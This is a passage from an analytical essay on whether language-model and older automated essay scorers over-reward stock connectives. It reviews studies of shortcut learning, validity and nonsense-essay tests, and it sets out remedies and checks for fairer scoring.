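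| Count the connectives | Works | Works | Fails |
| Judge whether the ideas fit together | Works | Works | Works |

A model that counts connectives and one that judges ideas could both agree with human graders on new essays from the same exam, so this agreement isn't enough to distinguish them. To find out which cue a model relies on, Geirhos and colleagues recommend examples in which two cues conflict, such as a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, which standard image networks label an elephant. The library passage that has a "First" and a "Second" but no argument presents a similar conflict.

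They also borrow a rule from animal psychology, which is not to credit an animal, or a machine, with a higher ability when something simpler would explain its success. For example, rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls turned out to be smelling the paint. The rule is sensible, but showing that a particular model takes a shortcut requires separate evidence.

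The case that language models take one with connectives rests on four premises:

1. In the text that models learn from, connectives accompany good essays.
2. A model can register connectives without following the ideas they join.
3. Connectives influence the model's output.
4. In some real essays, connectives and coherence come apart.

### Connectives in the text that models learn from

Some evidence suggests that better essays contain more connectives. Human scores for the ASAP essays rose with the number of transition phrases, and many rubrics include the use of such words as a criterion. Wang and colleagues compared the criteria of four major English tests (IELTS, TOEFL, TOEIC and PTE Academic) with those of ELLIPSE. All five emphasize organization, which the researchers summarize as including cohesive devices as well as logical structure. Language models are trained on huge amounts of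 web text, which presumably includes these rubrics, sample essays and teachers' advice about them.

The association may be too weak to matter, however. Most of the correlation in the ASAP essays could come from length, and the experts in Crossley and McNamara's study found essays with fewer cohesive cues, if anything, more coherent. A program could predict scores much better by counting words than by counting connectives, and some apparently do something close to that. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* reports that trained scoring systems tended to give longer responses higher scores even when the added text was false or unrelated to the question.

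The developers of the leading models do not publish their training text, so nobody outside the companies can check by counting whether it teaches models to associate connectives with good essays. This is plausible, but it remains a guess for the models that teachers use.

### Registering a connective without following the ideas

*Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a model can depend on a single connective. The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters to label how each message in a chat relates to earlier ones, using labels such as contrast, result and narration. A typical contrast is "I have bad news" followed by "but it's an easy fix". The chats came from pairs of players building structures in Minecraft, and GPT-5.1 had translated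 them from English into Japanese.

The researchers then removed one connective at a time from the test messages. They measured the effect with the F1-score, which combines the share of a model's "contrast" labels that are correct with the share of real contrasts it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Removing "demo" ("but") cut the F1-score for contrast from 0.73 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.77 to 0.14 in the other. The first model had labelled 46 messages containing "demo" as contrasts, and it kept that label for only 2 of them after the word was removed.

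Removing other connectives had much less effect. Without "dakara" ("so"), the first model kept 41 of its 42 "elaboration" labels. Removing "sorekara" ("and then") had an intermediate effect. It changed 15 of the 46 "narration" labels, but the F1-score for narration barely changed because most narrations in the chats did not contain the word. A model can therefore change its answer in a third of the cases where a connective occurs while its overall score stays almost the same.

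In another test, Tomisaki and colleagues replaced the text of all the earlier messages with a placeholder, leaving only the latest message and the correct labels for how the earlier ones were related. The first model's average F1-score fell only from 0.81 to 0.75. A version trained on the original English chats still recognized contrasts with an F1-score of 0.77, the same as before, although it could no longer see what the message contrasted with. When the researchers restored the text and removed the labels instead, the first model's average dropped to 0.47, so it had relied more on the pattern of earlier relations than on what the players had written.

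These models labelled game chat rather than grading essays, so the figures don't measure how much a grader relies on "first". The researchers also didn't ask people to label the messages without "demo". Some of the contrasts may have been hard for anyone to see without that word, in which case the models were right to depend on it.

The best objection to the premise is that a model may respond to a connective because it represents the relation the connective expresses. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, gave GPT-2 the beginning of a sentence and two possible endings. The correct ending was "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". With some training on the task, GPT-2 chose correctly about 80% of the time. A program that only detected the presence of a connective could not do this, because both versions have one.

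Miao and Kan also found that about 0.2% of the network's connections were enough to recover around 90% of its preference for the right ending. The connections they found using one system for classifying relations such as cause and contrast also worked well on texts that linguists had annotated under other systems. This suggests that the network has a shared representation of these relations, not just a separate response to each word.

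The objection is weaker for stock connectives than for "but" and "so". "Second" mostly adds an item, as "and" does, and for relations of this type, the connections that Miao and Kan found did no better than a set borrowed from an unrelated task. Some of the choices may also have been easy, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings in simple language, and a model could choose the right ending in many cases by learning that bad news tends to follow "but".

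A model can follow the ideas in a text and still react to surface cues. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The researchers measured how unexpected the last "apple" was for each model. For all ten, it was more unexpected than when Megan had eaten an apple the day before, so they registered that the story did not hold together. But the mention of the uneaten apple still made the word less unexpected than when the story had not mentioned an apple at all.

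Psychologists call this a coherence illusion, and human readers are subject to it too. Takmaz and colleagues did not test connectives of the kind found in essays. "Again" appeared in every version, and a repeated noun misled the models. Their results do suggest that the premise should be a matter of degree, since a model can follow a text well enough to detect a gap even when a familiar word makes the gap harder to detect.

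### Nonsense essays and machine graders

The clearest evidence that surface cues influence scores comes from older machine graders. In 2014, Les Perelman, who had directed writing programs at MIT, and three students built BABEL, a program that generates an essay of pompous nonsense from up to three keywords. One of its sentences reads "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting 38 of these essays to a GRE practice site, where e-rater graded them from 1 to 6. None scored below 4, and 16 got a 6.

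Perelman's explanation is that such systems measure proxies instead of constructs. A construct is the quality a test is meant to measure, such as good word choice. A proxy is something countable that usually goes with it, such as the share of rare words. He compares this to judging how well read people are by the bookshelves in their homes, even though an interior decorator can buy books by the foot.

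Educational Testing Service, which makes e-rater, did not dispute the scores. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays and found that most got a 4 or 5. They thought the essays scored well because they had enough features of good writing, including correct spelling, sophisticated vocabulary and "paragraphs with transition terms". In response, they built a detector that separated BABEL essays from real ones without error and flagged fewer than 100 of about 435,000 essays from real exams.

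Perelman replied that the detector was unnecessary, since no student can run BABEL during an exam. He doubted that it would catch what students can do, which is memorize long words and pad their paragraphs. The detector also did little to help e-rater judge coherence, because BABEL essays can be identified by their odd vocabulary alone. A newer version of e-rater included a measure of coherence, based partly on transition cues. Cahill and colleagues compared its values for nonsense and for real essays with similar scores, using a statistic that is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. For one type of essay, the statistic was 1 for the measure of rare vocabulary but only 0.22 for the measure of coherence, which suggests that counting transition cues is a poor way to detect nonsense that contains them.

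BABEL does not show how much the connectives contributed. Length probably mattered more, since 14 of the 16 essays with the top score had between 950 and 999 words. Cahill and colleagues mention a more specific result from 2001, when experts tried to write essays that would fool e-rater. The strategies that worked included adding discourse cues, varying sentences and using sophisticated vocabulary.

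Neural networks trained on scored essays had similar weaknesses. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested three of them on the ASAP essays. "Overstable" means that large changes to an essay hardly affect its score. Deleting 40% of the words, chosen as the least influential, changed one network's scores by less than 1%. "Oversensitive" means that tiny changes have large effects. Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" to answers to one question raised the scores from a network called SkipFlow by half the scale on average. Two experienced human raters said that the heavily changed essays deserved lower scores, and that the essays with a few stray words deserved slightly lower ones.

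Both faults can arise when a score depends on only a few words, because changing those words affects the score greatly, while changing the rest of the essay has no effect. Singla and colleagues concluded that the networks treated an essay as a bag of words, making little use of word order or context.

Connectives do not seem to have been especially important to these networks. Singla and colleagues list the words that received the most credit on a question about library censorship, and none is a stock connective. SkipFlow gave almost no weight to "but". Singla and colleagues also found no sign that rare words earned extra credit, contrary to what Perelman had reported for e-rater. The cues a scorer rewards therefore depend on the scorer and its training essays, and they can be quite accidental. On another question, one of the words associated with the lowest score was the misspelling "conclution",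 which a network could learn to penalize without learning anything about conclusions.

### What carries over to prompted models

Most of these findings do not apply directly to prompted models. Singla and colleagues trained their networks on the answers to one question at a time, using only the human scores as a guide, so any word that happened to be associated with high scores could become a shortcut. Prompting GPT-4 does not fit it to a set of scored essays, so if it has a shortcut, the shortcut must come from its more general training or from the rubric in the prompt. GPT-4 also lowered its scores for essays with shuffled sentences, while BERT's scores hardly changed.

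The older work therefore does not show that prompted models score by surface cues. Good evidence that connectives influence these models' output exists only for their comments. GPT-4's scores did not change for the four essays that Yoon and colleagues edited, and Walsh and Ivan tested a memorized sentence that was not a connective.

### Real essays in which the words and the ideas disagree

Students do write essays that use many connectives but barely connect their ideas. Perelman quotes the writing scholar Kenneth Bruffee, who described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in 1983. The students had tried to make their essays coherent by repeating "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Essay e5 from the 2023 study is a milder case, which uses four stock connectives and repeats its point.

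Test preparation can make such essays more common. In 2012, researchers at Educational Testing Service found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. One explanation they considered was that coaching schools had students memorize large chunks of text that were grammatical and well structured but somewhat off topic. Geirhos and colleagues note that essay questions discourage rote learning better than multiple-choice questions do, because rote learners usually fail them. Essay questions have this advantage only if the grader can tell a memorized structure from an argument.

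One could object that these essays are too rare to matter. Nobody seems to have counted how many essays in the public collections combine stock connectives with unlinked ideas, or link ideas well without connectives. In Bruffee's case, the human readers also saw at once what the students had done.

Even a rare fault can be serious for the students it affects. Suppose that 2 essays in 100 have connectives in place of an argument, and that a model gives each of them half a point too much. The average score rises by only 0.01 points and QWK barely changes, but two students have each gained half a point they did not earn. Such essays could also become more common if students learned that connectives raise scores, so counting them now would not show how common they will be later.

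### Four explanations and what each predicts

Explanations other than a learned shortcut could also account for what Yoon and colleagues saw. GPT-4 may have applied the rubric literally, since the ELLIPSE scale mentions transitional words in its top two bands. A general impression of each essay may have affected its scores for every trait. Or its comments may have had no causal connection to its scores. These explanations lead to different predictions.

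| Explanation | Score when connectives are added to an incoherent essay | The same test with a rubric that gives connectives no credit | Effect on a separate grammar score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned association | Rises | Still rises, at least partly | Little or none | Praise for connectives tends to go with higher scores |
| Literal reading of the rubric | Rises if the rubric rewards transitions | Does not rise | None | Follow the wording of the rubric |
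| General impression | Rises if the essay looks better overall | Still rises, at least partly | Rises with the cohesion score | Faults in one trait bring criticism of others |
| Comments without a causal tie | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Praise may appear when the connectives did not affect the score |

The idea that comments have no causal tie to the score implies nothing about the scores themselves, so it is compatible with any of the other ideas. It has fairly good support, since comments changed in the 2023 editing exercise while scores stayed the same. This does not prove that comments and scores are always independent.

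GPT-4's comments mostly reworded the rubric, so a literal reading of the rubric explains much of their language but not their mistakes. GPT-4 complained that essay e5 lacked transitional words, but a literal reader would have found the four stock connectives in it. A literal reader would also have to penalize the mechanical use of connectives, which the ELLIPSE scale counts as a fault in band 3. GPT-4 seems to have borrowed the rubric's phrases without always checking whether they applied.

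Both comments and scores show signs that a general impression of the essay affects how models grade individual traits. In an example from Wang and colleagues, misspelled words also made GPT-4 harsher on organization. In the steering experiments on small models, the direction for cohesion was hardly better at correcting a low cohesion score than the directions for most other traits. A general impression could explain why connectives also raise the scores for grammar and vocabulary, but not why connectives improve that impression.

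The learned association has the least support so far, at least for prompted models. Transition phrases appeared to have little relation to older models' scores after controlling for length, and Qwen3.5-27B still gave low ratings to passages that joined unrelated ideas with "but". These results suggest that models don't give a large bonus for just any connective. They could still give a small one, especially to middling essays whose ideas are only loosely related.

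A learned association will be hard to separate from a literal reading of the rubric. A model whose training data included many rubrics may reward transitions even when the rubric in the prompt doesn't mention them. Deleting any mention of transitions from the prompt may therefore have no effect on its grades, even if the model learned its preference from rubrics.

A partial test is possible without new essays, because Kucia and colleagues already have scores for the ELLIPSE essays from both a short prompt and the full rubric. They could check whether connectives per hundred words predict the cohesion scores better under the full rubric. If so, the rubric's wording is probably part of the cause. Essays with more connectives differ in other ways too, but those differences are the same under both prompts.

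A stronger test would score every version in the four-version experiment under three rubrics: one that rewards transitional words, one that does not mention them, and one that tells the model to give no credit for them. The model would score cohesion and grammar in separate requests so that one score could not influence the other. If adding "First" and "Second" to an incoherent essay raised both scores equally, that would suggest the words had improved the model's general impression of the essay. If only the cohesion score rose, the third rubric would help to show why. An increase that remained under that rubric could not be explained by the model following instructions, but the result would be harder to interpret if the increase disappeared, because a model may be able to suppress a learned association when told to.

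## When missing connectives should cost marks, and how to build a fairer scorer

Whether a bias toward connectives makes a score unfair depends on what the test is meant to measure. Taking off a point for a missing "second" is a mistake in a test of how well students argue, but may be correct in a test of how well learners of English use linking words. Testing specialists call this a question of validity, which is how far the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score.

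### Two ways for a score to be invalid

In his 1989 chapter *Validity*, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, described two faults a score can have. One is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the score. A mathematics test made of long word problems has this fault if weak readers fail questions whose mathematics they could do. The other is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. A driving test without any parking would have this fault.

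A scorer that relies heavily on stock connectives to judge coherence can have both faults at once. It might add half a point for "First" and "Second" in the library passage about the new roof, where the words do nothing for the ideas, and also overlook the reasoning in the passage that argues well without such words. Fixing the first fault would not fix the second. A model that ignored connectives altogether would stop adding the half point, but it might still fail to recognize how the crowded bedrooms support Sunday opening.

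For a score that reports cohesion, the first fault mostly disappears, but the second remains if the scorer ignores every cohesive tie except connectives.

Consistency doesn't make up for either fault. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) describes the case for trusting a test as a chain of assumptions, including that its scores are consistent and that they show how someone would perform outside the test. If an early assumption fails, so do the later ones. A scorer that took half a point off every essay without a "second" would be consistent, but a university that used its scores to choose students would be choosing them partly by whether they had used that word.

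### What an essay without connectives reveals

The argument against deducting marks for missing connectives is that a coherence score should depend only on how well the ideas fit together. Ideas can fit together without stock connectives, so two essays can be equally coherent even if only one uses them. A scorer that gives the other essay a lower mark for lacking them is measuring something other than coherence.

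The conclusion that missing connectives shouldn't cost marks holds only for tests of coherence. The best objection is that many essays come from language tests, and using "however" or "as a result" correctly is part of knowing English. If a learner never uses such connectives, the examiner has no evidence that they can. On this view, deducting marks for missing connectives is as reasonable as deducting them for an essay written entirely in the present tense.

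The objection shows that such deductions aren't always invalid. But it supports a deduction only if missing connectives are good evidence that the learner can't use them, and that depends on the class. In a hypothetical class of 100 beginners, half can use linking words. If linking words are missing from the essays of 20% of the learners who can use them and 60% of those who can't, the examiner will get 10 such essays from learners who can and 30 from learners who can't, so a deduction would be right three times out of four. In an advanced class where 90 of the 100 can use linking words, the same percentages give 18 essays from learners who can and 6 from learners who can't, so three out of four deductions would be wrong.

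To test whether learners can use linking words, an examiner can set a task that needs them, such as joining pairs of sentences or explaining to a visitor why the museum is closed and what to do instead. Both tasks require learners to express a cause and a contrast. An open essay tests this poorly, because nobody has to write "however" in it.

The objection is also weaker for stock connectives than for other linking words. Using "although" correctly shows some grasp of contrast and of English sentence structure, whereas opening a paragraph with "Second" shows little more than an ability to number points.

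### A beginner, a skilled writer and a story

A beginner writes, "First, my school is near my house. Second, my friends are there." A language test for beginners should give some credit for "first" and "second", since the learner has used both words correctly to mark two separate reasons. A test of argument could give a little credit too, because in a text with many errors the numbering may be the only way to tell where one reason ends and the next begins. The credit would be undeserved only if the second point repeated the first. If the beginner left the words out and the reader could no longer separate the reasons, the essay would be less coherent and a lower mark would be fair.

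A skilled writer might make an argument without "first" or "in conclusion": "The school is five minutes from my door. Even if it were an hour away I would go, because everyone I know goes there." A test of argument would have no reason to deduct marks here, and a language test would have hardly more. "Even if" and "because" are harder to use than "first", and "there" ties the end of the second sentence to the school in the first. A checklist with a box for transitional words and none for "even if" leaves out part of what the test is meant to measure, even if examiners must apply the same checklist to everyone.

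Narratives need different connectives. A story might read, "The bus broke down on the bridge. Mr Ortiz shared out his sandwiches. By the time the tow truck came, we had sung every song we knew." Readers assume that events happened in the order they are told, so "first" and "next" would add nothing, and "in conclusion" would not fit. The writer needs "by the time" because it shows that the singing went on while they waited. A scorer could fairly deduct marks if a missing time expression left the reader unsure what happened when. Human scores for the ASAP patience essays rose with the variety of transition phrases, but that doesn't show that each story needed more of them.

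In all three cases, a missing connective is a fault when adding it would help a reader see how the ideas are related. A grader can check this by inserting one, and should deduct marks only if it makes the text clearer.

### What happens to learners who add transitions

Learners who follow advice to add transitional words may make their essays worse. A learner might write, "Many students share a bedroom. Furthermore, they have no quiet place to study." The lack of quiet is a result of sharing a bedroom, but "furthermore" presents it as an extra point. Most readers would see the connection without the word.

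Teachers of English knew about this problem long before language models. Crewe (1990), in *The Illogic of Logical Connectives*, criticized textbooks that list connectives in groups as if they were interchangeable. He argued that learners then scatter connectives through their writing to make it look logical, which at best clutters the text and at worst confuses the argument.

Granger and Tyson (1996), in *Connector Usage in the English Essay Writing of Native and Non-native EFL Speakers of English*, compared essays by French-speaking learners with essays by native speakers. They expected the learners to overuse connectives but found no overuse overall. The learners overused some, such as "moreover" and "indeed", which add to a point or stress it, and underused others, such as "however" and "therefore", which change the direction of an argument or advance it. If this holds for other learners,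 the advice to use more transitional words is too vague to help. A student could follow it by adding another "moreover" when the essay needs a "however", or a second idea for "however" to introduce.

An essay can also lose marks for using too many connectives. *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024) prints a student's essay about prisons that received 3.5 out of 4 for cohesion, losing half a point because it began sentences with "and" and "but" a little too often. Its overall score was only 2.5, mainly because its argument was unpersuasive and some ideas lacked development, which more transitions would not have fixed.

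Better feedback would ask how the student's ideas are related before recommending a connective. A question such as "What does your third paragraph add to your second?" makes the student look at the ideas. The student may then see that a connective would help, or that one paragraph should be cut.

### Separate scores for ideas and for linking words

Several remedies might make a model fairer to essays without stock connectives, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of them reduces a bias toward connectives. Researchers have mostly measured agreement with human scores, which can improve even if the bias remains.

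A remedy that raises a model's agreement with human scores does not necessarily make the model give more weight to ideas. In *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025) added ten counts to the prompt, such as the numbers of words, sentences and nouns, and told the model that higher counts typically go with higher grades. This is close to telling it to take a shortcut. Yet on the ASAP essays, the average QWK of the small model Mistral 7B rose from 0.454 to 0.492, while that of GPT-4 fell from 0.499 to 0.488.

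The simplest remedy is to score ideas and linking words separately. Li and Ng did this in ICLE++, a collection of 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English. Two trained annotators scored each essay on ten traits, including coherence and cohesion. The table paraphrases those two scales.

| Score | Coherence | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sensible transitions between ideas; usually very easy to understand | Appropriate transition words and phrases that show how statements connect |
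| 3 | A few slightly confusing transitions between ideas | Some transition words, but more would help somewhat |
| 2 | Several confusing jumps between ideas | Few transition words, and more would help greatly |
| 1 | A fragmented collection of separate ideas | Almost no transition words, though readers need them to understand the connections |

With these scales, a grader could give the library passage about the roof and the football match a 1 for coherence and perhaps a 3 for cohesion. The passage that argues well without stock connectives would get a 4 for coherence. Its cohesion score is less clear, because the lower bands are worded as if an essay with few transition words would be better with more. Separate scales leave open whether an essay should lose marks for missing connectives, but they confine any loss to a score that is explicitly about connectives.

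The annotators distinguished coherence from cohesion. Their scores for the two traits correlated at 0.48, whereas coherence correlated at 0.58 with the persuasiveness of the argument and at 0.57 with technical quality, which covers grammar and spelling. They agreed less about coherence (QWK 0.66) than about cohesion (0.72). Li and Ng attribute this to the subjective judgement that coherence requires, while graders can more easily agree on whether a writer has used linking words. A test provider could be tempted to prefer cohesion scores because they look more reliable.

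Machines have done much worse. Li and Ng trained four scoring systems, based on designs from 2020 to 2023, to predict the traits. The systems' QWK with the human scores was 0.14 to 0.28 for cohesion and 0.13 to 0.16 for coherence. None of the four was a prompted language model, which might do better. Still, the results show that a system can output a coherence score without being able to judge coherence.

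ICLE++ would be a good dataset for testing whether connectives bias a scorer, by comparing essays with equal human scores for coherence. Most of its essays have 500 to 600 words, so length would distort a count of connectives much less than in the ASAP essays.

### Shorter rubrics and corrected scores

A developer could also shorten the rubric to leave out any mention of transitional words. Kucia and colleagues found that the shorter of their two prompts, which only named the traits, worked much better for cohesion in the ELLIPSE essays. Given only the trait names, Llama 3.1 70B had a QWK of 0.57 for cohesion, and its scores averaged 0.12 points below the human scores. With the full rubric, its QWK fell to 0.41 and its scores averaged 0.55 points below the human scores.

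Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of six traits interfere with one another and push the model towards overly strict rules of thumb. The rubric's wording about cohesive devices may have contributed. The full rubric lowered the average score for cohesion by 0.43 points, more than for any other trait, while the scores for grammar and conventions rose slightly. This pattern could mean that the model began to penalize essays for lacking the devices the rubric lists, or that it became stricter about organization, which the rubric also describes.

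Shortening a rubric does not always reduce accuracy in holistic scoring either. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, compared a 375-word rubric with a 78-word summary on all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, the two versions produced nearly the same agreement with human scores, and agreement was lower with no rubric. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with human scores as the rubric became more detailed. The summary's criteria include "smooth flow" and clear organization but don't mention transitional words, so a rubric can leave them out and still work about as well as a longer one. Leaving them out may not stop a model from giving credit for them, since it may have learned to do so from rubrics in its training data.

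Kucia and colleagues also recommend correcting a model's scores. The developer has people score a small sample, works out how far the model's scores are from theirs on average, and subtracts that amount from every later score:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S_{\text{model}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(S_i^{\text{model}} - S_i^{\text{human}}\right)$$

Five to 10 essays were enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B scored cohesion too low with the full rubric. The error was smaller with the short prompt and took 70 to 85 essays to detect. Kucia and colleagues did not test the correction.

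Adding a constant to correct the model's average error would not remove a bias about connectives, because it moves every score by the same amount. Say two essays both deserve a 3, and the model gives 3.2 to the one with stock connectives and 2.4 to the one without. These scores are 0.2 points too low on average, so the correction raises them to 3.4 and 2.6. The average is now right, but the gap between the two is still 0.8.

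Correcting scores separately for essays with and without stock connectives would close the gap, but only if the human scores were free of the same bias. It would also apply the same correction to every essay with stock connectives, including those in which they help the reader follow the argument. A student who learned of the correction would have a reason to delete the connectives.

### Using relations and predictability

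Some researchers have tried to give scorers better evidence of coherence than the text alone provides. Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, first run two kinds of software over a text. One finds nouns and pronouns that refer to the same thing in different sentences. The other, a discourse parser, labels the relation between neighbouring sentences, such as reason, result or plain conjunction. The scorer then receives the text along with these links, either through extra layers in a neural network or as a list in the prompt.

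Both kinds of link matter. In one of their examples, a strike prevents John from getting to the airport. If the last sentence began "So, Maria couldn't get to the airport", the word "so" would still signal a result, but readers would wonder who Maria was.

Adding both kinds of link raised the accuracy of a prompted Llama 3.1 8B from 41% to 47% on texts that experts had rated low, medium or high for coherence. A version that Liu and Strube had trained on such texts improved less, from 59% to 61%. They also tested TOEFL essays, which were labelled for overall quality rather than coherence. For one essay question, a trained system's accuracy rose from 67% to 81% on low-rated essays and barely fell on high-rated ones.

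One of their printed cases is relevant to the complaint about connectives. An email that wanders between unrelated topics had a low human rating. Given only the text, Llama rated its coherence as medium and mentioned "the presence of a few cohesive elements". When the prompt also listed the relations, Llama gave a low rating and explained that they were mostly conjunctions, with no stronger logical connection between the ideas. A fairer scorer would need to make this kind of correction. But this is a single case, and Llama's explanation may not reflect what changed its rating.

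The parser could also reintroduce the bias. Parsers usually rely on a connective when there is one, and the models that Tomisaki and colleagues tested failed to recognize most contrasts once "but" was removed. If a student writes "therefore" between two unrelated sentences, a parser may label the second as a result of the first, and the scorer will then receive that false link as evidence. The method is plausible for plain lists of points, but it could worsen the scoring of essays that misuse connectives.

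Another approach avoids labels altogether. Sequentiality is a measure of how much easier it becomes for a language model to predict a sentence when it has the preceding sentences as well as the topic. Sunny and colleagues found that one part of the formula does most of the work, namely how surprising each sentence is in its context:

$$\text{surprise}(s_i) = -\frac{1}{|s_i|}\,\log p\,(s_i \mid \text{topic},\, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

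Here $s_i$ is the sentence, $|s_i|$ is its length in words or pieces of words, and $p$ is the probability the language model gives the sentence. The full measure subtracts this value from the sentence's surprise when the model is given only the topic. In the ELLIPSE essays, surprise in context fitted the human cohesion scores much better than the full measure did. Used alone, surprise in context predicted the scores less well than a prompted model did, and it was useful mainly when added to simple counts such as the number of words.

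The formula can be biased towards connectives even though it contains no list of them. With logarithms to base 2, a sentence of four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 has surprise values of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. If the previous paragraph began with "First", the word "Second" is easy to predict at the start of this sentence. If "Second" is added with a probability of 1/2 and the other probabilities stay the same, the average falls to 9/5, or 1.8, and the sentence appears to fit its context better although its content is the same.

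Leaving connectives out of the calculation would remove this effect. Even then, the measure might not be specific to coherence, since it improved predictions for every trait that Sunny and colleagues examined. It may partly reflect general fluency in English.

### Limiting what a model can affect

A test provider can limit the damage the bias does instead of trying to remove it. The Duolingo English Test, which Duolingo says is scored by automated models, takes this approach. *Inside the Scorer* explains that the developers divide the writing construct into parts and measure features of each. A language model's rating may be one of those features, but it can affect the total score only through the part it belongs to. Duolingo's researchers write that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

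If a total is the average of four equally weighted parts and a model overrates coherence by half a point because of stock connectives, the total rises by only an eighth of a point. Anyone checking the score can see which part the extra credit came from. With a single holistic score, nobody could tell whether "first" had also led the model to overrate the grammar.

The coherence rating itself stays biased, however, and whether the scores are truly separate depends on how the developers build the system. Asking one model for four scores in one prompt is not enough, because its general impression of the essay may affect all of them. Separate requests would help, though in the steering experiments on small models, even a score requested on its own seemed to depend on a general sense of quality.

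Dividing writing into measurable parts also risks Messick's second fault, since developers may leave out whatever they can't measure automatically. *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025) compared the Duolingo test with the TOEFL and concluded that Duolingo's commitment to automated questions and scoring limits how fully its test can represent academic language proficiency. Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL, published the report and has an interest in that conclusion, but the concern is reasonable. Because connectives are easier to count than the quality of an argument is to measure, a test made of countable features may give connectives more weight than anyone intended.

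### Testing a scorer before using it

Any of these remedies could fail with a particular model or prompt, so a developer should test the finished scorer by editing the connectives in a set of essays. Ideally each essay would have the four versions described earlier, with linked or unlinked ideas and with or without stock connectives. People must also check the edits. The graders who checked the altered responses for *Inside the Scorer* knew that only one trait was meant to change and only had to name it. A stricter check would also ask them whether anything else had changed.

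The developer should decide in advance how large an effect is acceptable, say 0.1 points in either direction, and approve the scorer only if the measured effect, plus or minus its margin of error, stays within that limit. Failing to detect an effect is not enough, because a small test will detect almost nothing. With the half-point spread assumed earlier, 50 essays give a margin of about 0.14 points, so the scorer could not pass even if the measured effect were zero. With 400 essays, the margin falls to about 0.05, so a measured effect of 0.03 would pass. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

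The method in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (October 2026) could help developers decide what to test. Model judges compare essays in pairs, and the method then breaks each essay's total into scores for named features, such as thesis control. In the ELLIPSE essays, the features shared by at least three of the four judges concerned vocabulary, mechanics and organization. In ASAP 2.0, the features shared by all four included thesis control and argument development. The judges agreed much more on which features mattered than on how much they mattered. For example, the measure of how strongly sentence-level control separated the ASAP 2.0 essays ranged from 0.82 to 2.11 across judges.

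If transitional words turned up as a feature with a large effect, the developer would know to look more closely, but only editing the essays could show whether the words themselves changed the score.

A scorer that fails the test may need only a simple repair. Before asking the model for a coherence score, the developer could have a program delete words such as "First", "Second" and "In conclusion" from the start of each sentence, but keep them for the cohesion score. The model would then receive the same text whether or not the essay had these openers, so the coherence score would differ only by the model's random variation. The repair would leave a misused "therefore" in place, and it would remove openers that a weak writer's readers may need. It also would not make the model better at following an argument, so the developer would still have to check that essays with linked ideas score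 higher than essays without them.
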